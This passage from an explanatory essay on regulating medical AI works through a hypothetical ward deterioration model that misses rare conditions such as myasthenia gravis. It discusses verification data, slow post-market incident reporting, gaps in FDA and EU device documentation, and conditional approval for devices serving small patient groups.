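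AMLAS also requires separate verification data, which the developers never see and which testers choose in order to make the model fail. The testers could ask muscle specialists for cases where a patient's breathing is failing but oxygen levels are normal. This is a better use of a few rare patients than adding them to a random test set, although so few cases still give only a very rough estimate of sensitivity.

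### Why monitoring finds rare failures slowly

Manufacturers in the United States and Europe must collect and report information about harm after sale. If there is one affected patient a month across the 40 hospitals and half of these patients are harmed, the ward model would cause or fail to prevent about six harmful events a year, or one per hospital every six or seven years. There is only about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the hospitals has two in the same year, as the hospital in the example did.

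Many events would go unreported, because when a patient with a severe muscle disease stops breathing, the disease seems to be the cause and nobody may think to check the software. If staff recognise and report one event in four, the company receives 1.5 reports a year on average and has a 22% chance of receiving none.

Reports also don't show how many patients did well. Suppose a quarter of patients would be harmed under ordinary care without the model. Six or more of the 12 patients in a year would then be harmed by chance about 5% of the time, so even if the company knew every outcome, six harmed patients would be only weak evidence that something was wrong.

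Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants to extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. After the first year, manufacturers of higher-risk devices could also update their safety reports every two years instead of every year under the proposals. The extra 15 days matter little when events are two months apart. The longer interval between safety reports could matter more, because a pattern that isn't visible in single incidents might go unexamined for another year.

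The United Kingdom is moving towards more monitoring. In October, the government accepted in full the recommendations of a national commission, which the medicines regulator published in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) describes a shift from a single assessment before sale towards collecting evidence throughout a product's life. This is sensible for common failures, because a product can perform differently in each hospital, but it can't replace a search before sale for the gaps that cause rare ones.

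Once someone suspects a problem with a particular disease, testing the model on old records is faster than waiting for reports. The company can ask the 40 hospitals for the records of every patient admitted with a severe attack in the past five years, about 60 people. Waiting for 29 new patients, the minimum for a claim of 90% sensitivity, would take almost two and a half years. However, earlier treatment may have hidden the signs of deterioration in the old records, and the company must keep the patients it uses for retraining out of the test.

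### What hospitals can learn before buying

A hospital considering the model would want to know whether the training data included patients like its own, but published summaries rarely include this information. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public documents for 692 devices. The documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied for only 3.6% of the devices, and omitted their age for 81.6%.

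*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), an earlier study of 130 devices, found that only 17 had a public summary reporting that the manufacturer had considered performance in demographic subgroups. For 59 devices, the summary did not give the number of patients in the evaluation. Public summaries mostly describe tests and usually contain less about training. The FDA may have seen more than it published, so a missing figure doesn't prove that the manufacturer failed to check.

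European products are no more transparent. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 authorised radiology products. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, and details of the training data were among the main omissions.

Better reporting of age, sex and race would not have revealed the ward model's fault, because fifteen patients with myasthenia gravis can go unnoticed in a data set whose demographics match the population exactly. A list of serious conditions with fewer than, say, 30 test patients would be more useful to the hospital, and the company could produce it with little extra work once it had done the kind of check that AMLAS requires.

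### Stricter rules and patients with rare diseases

Monitoring is slow, which is a strong reason for stricter data rules before sale. Without such rules, the ward model's fault would be discovered only through harm to patients, and the company has little commercial reason to look for a failure that affects 12 people a year. On the day of the Parliament committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the argument holds regardless of their motives, because an outside assessor can ask about a gap in the data that a manufacturer would rather not discuss.

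The opposing argument is that patients with rare diseases would lose useful tools. The Parliament's draft position, described in Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*, warned that a disproportionate regulatory burden could drive devices for small groups off the market. A fixed minimum number of patients would increase that risk. If the law required 29 test cases for each condition, none of the rare conditions in MIMIC-III would have enough.

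Excluding a group of patients can harm them even when the model works poorly for them. Suppose ward staff alone recognise 60% of severe myasthenia attacks in time. With the model, they recognise every attack it flags but only 40% of those it misses, because the lack of an alert reassures them. If the model detects half of the attacks, staff recognise 70% in time, so excluding these patients would be a mistake. If it detects one in ten, staff recognise only 46% in time, and the company should exclude them. The model helps if it detects more than a third of attacks. But if it detected attacks in five of ten test patients, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the company would not know whether the model helps.

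This uncertainty supports conditional approval more than a ban or an exemption. Under the draft, a "niche" device for a small patient group with no suitable alternative could get an initial certificate for five years, where appropriate. The manufacturer could renew it after completing the follow-up studies the notified body required. The ward model would not qualify, because it is meant for all patients, but a separate model for patients with muscle diseases might. At one patient a month, five years would provide about 60 cases, enough to distinguish a model that detects half of the attacks from one that detects one in ten. The hospitals would have to record every attack, including those the model missed.
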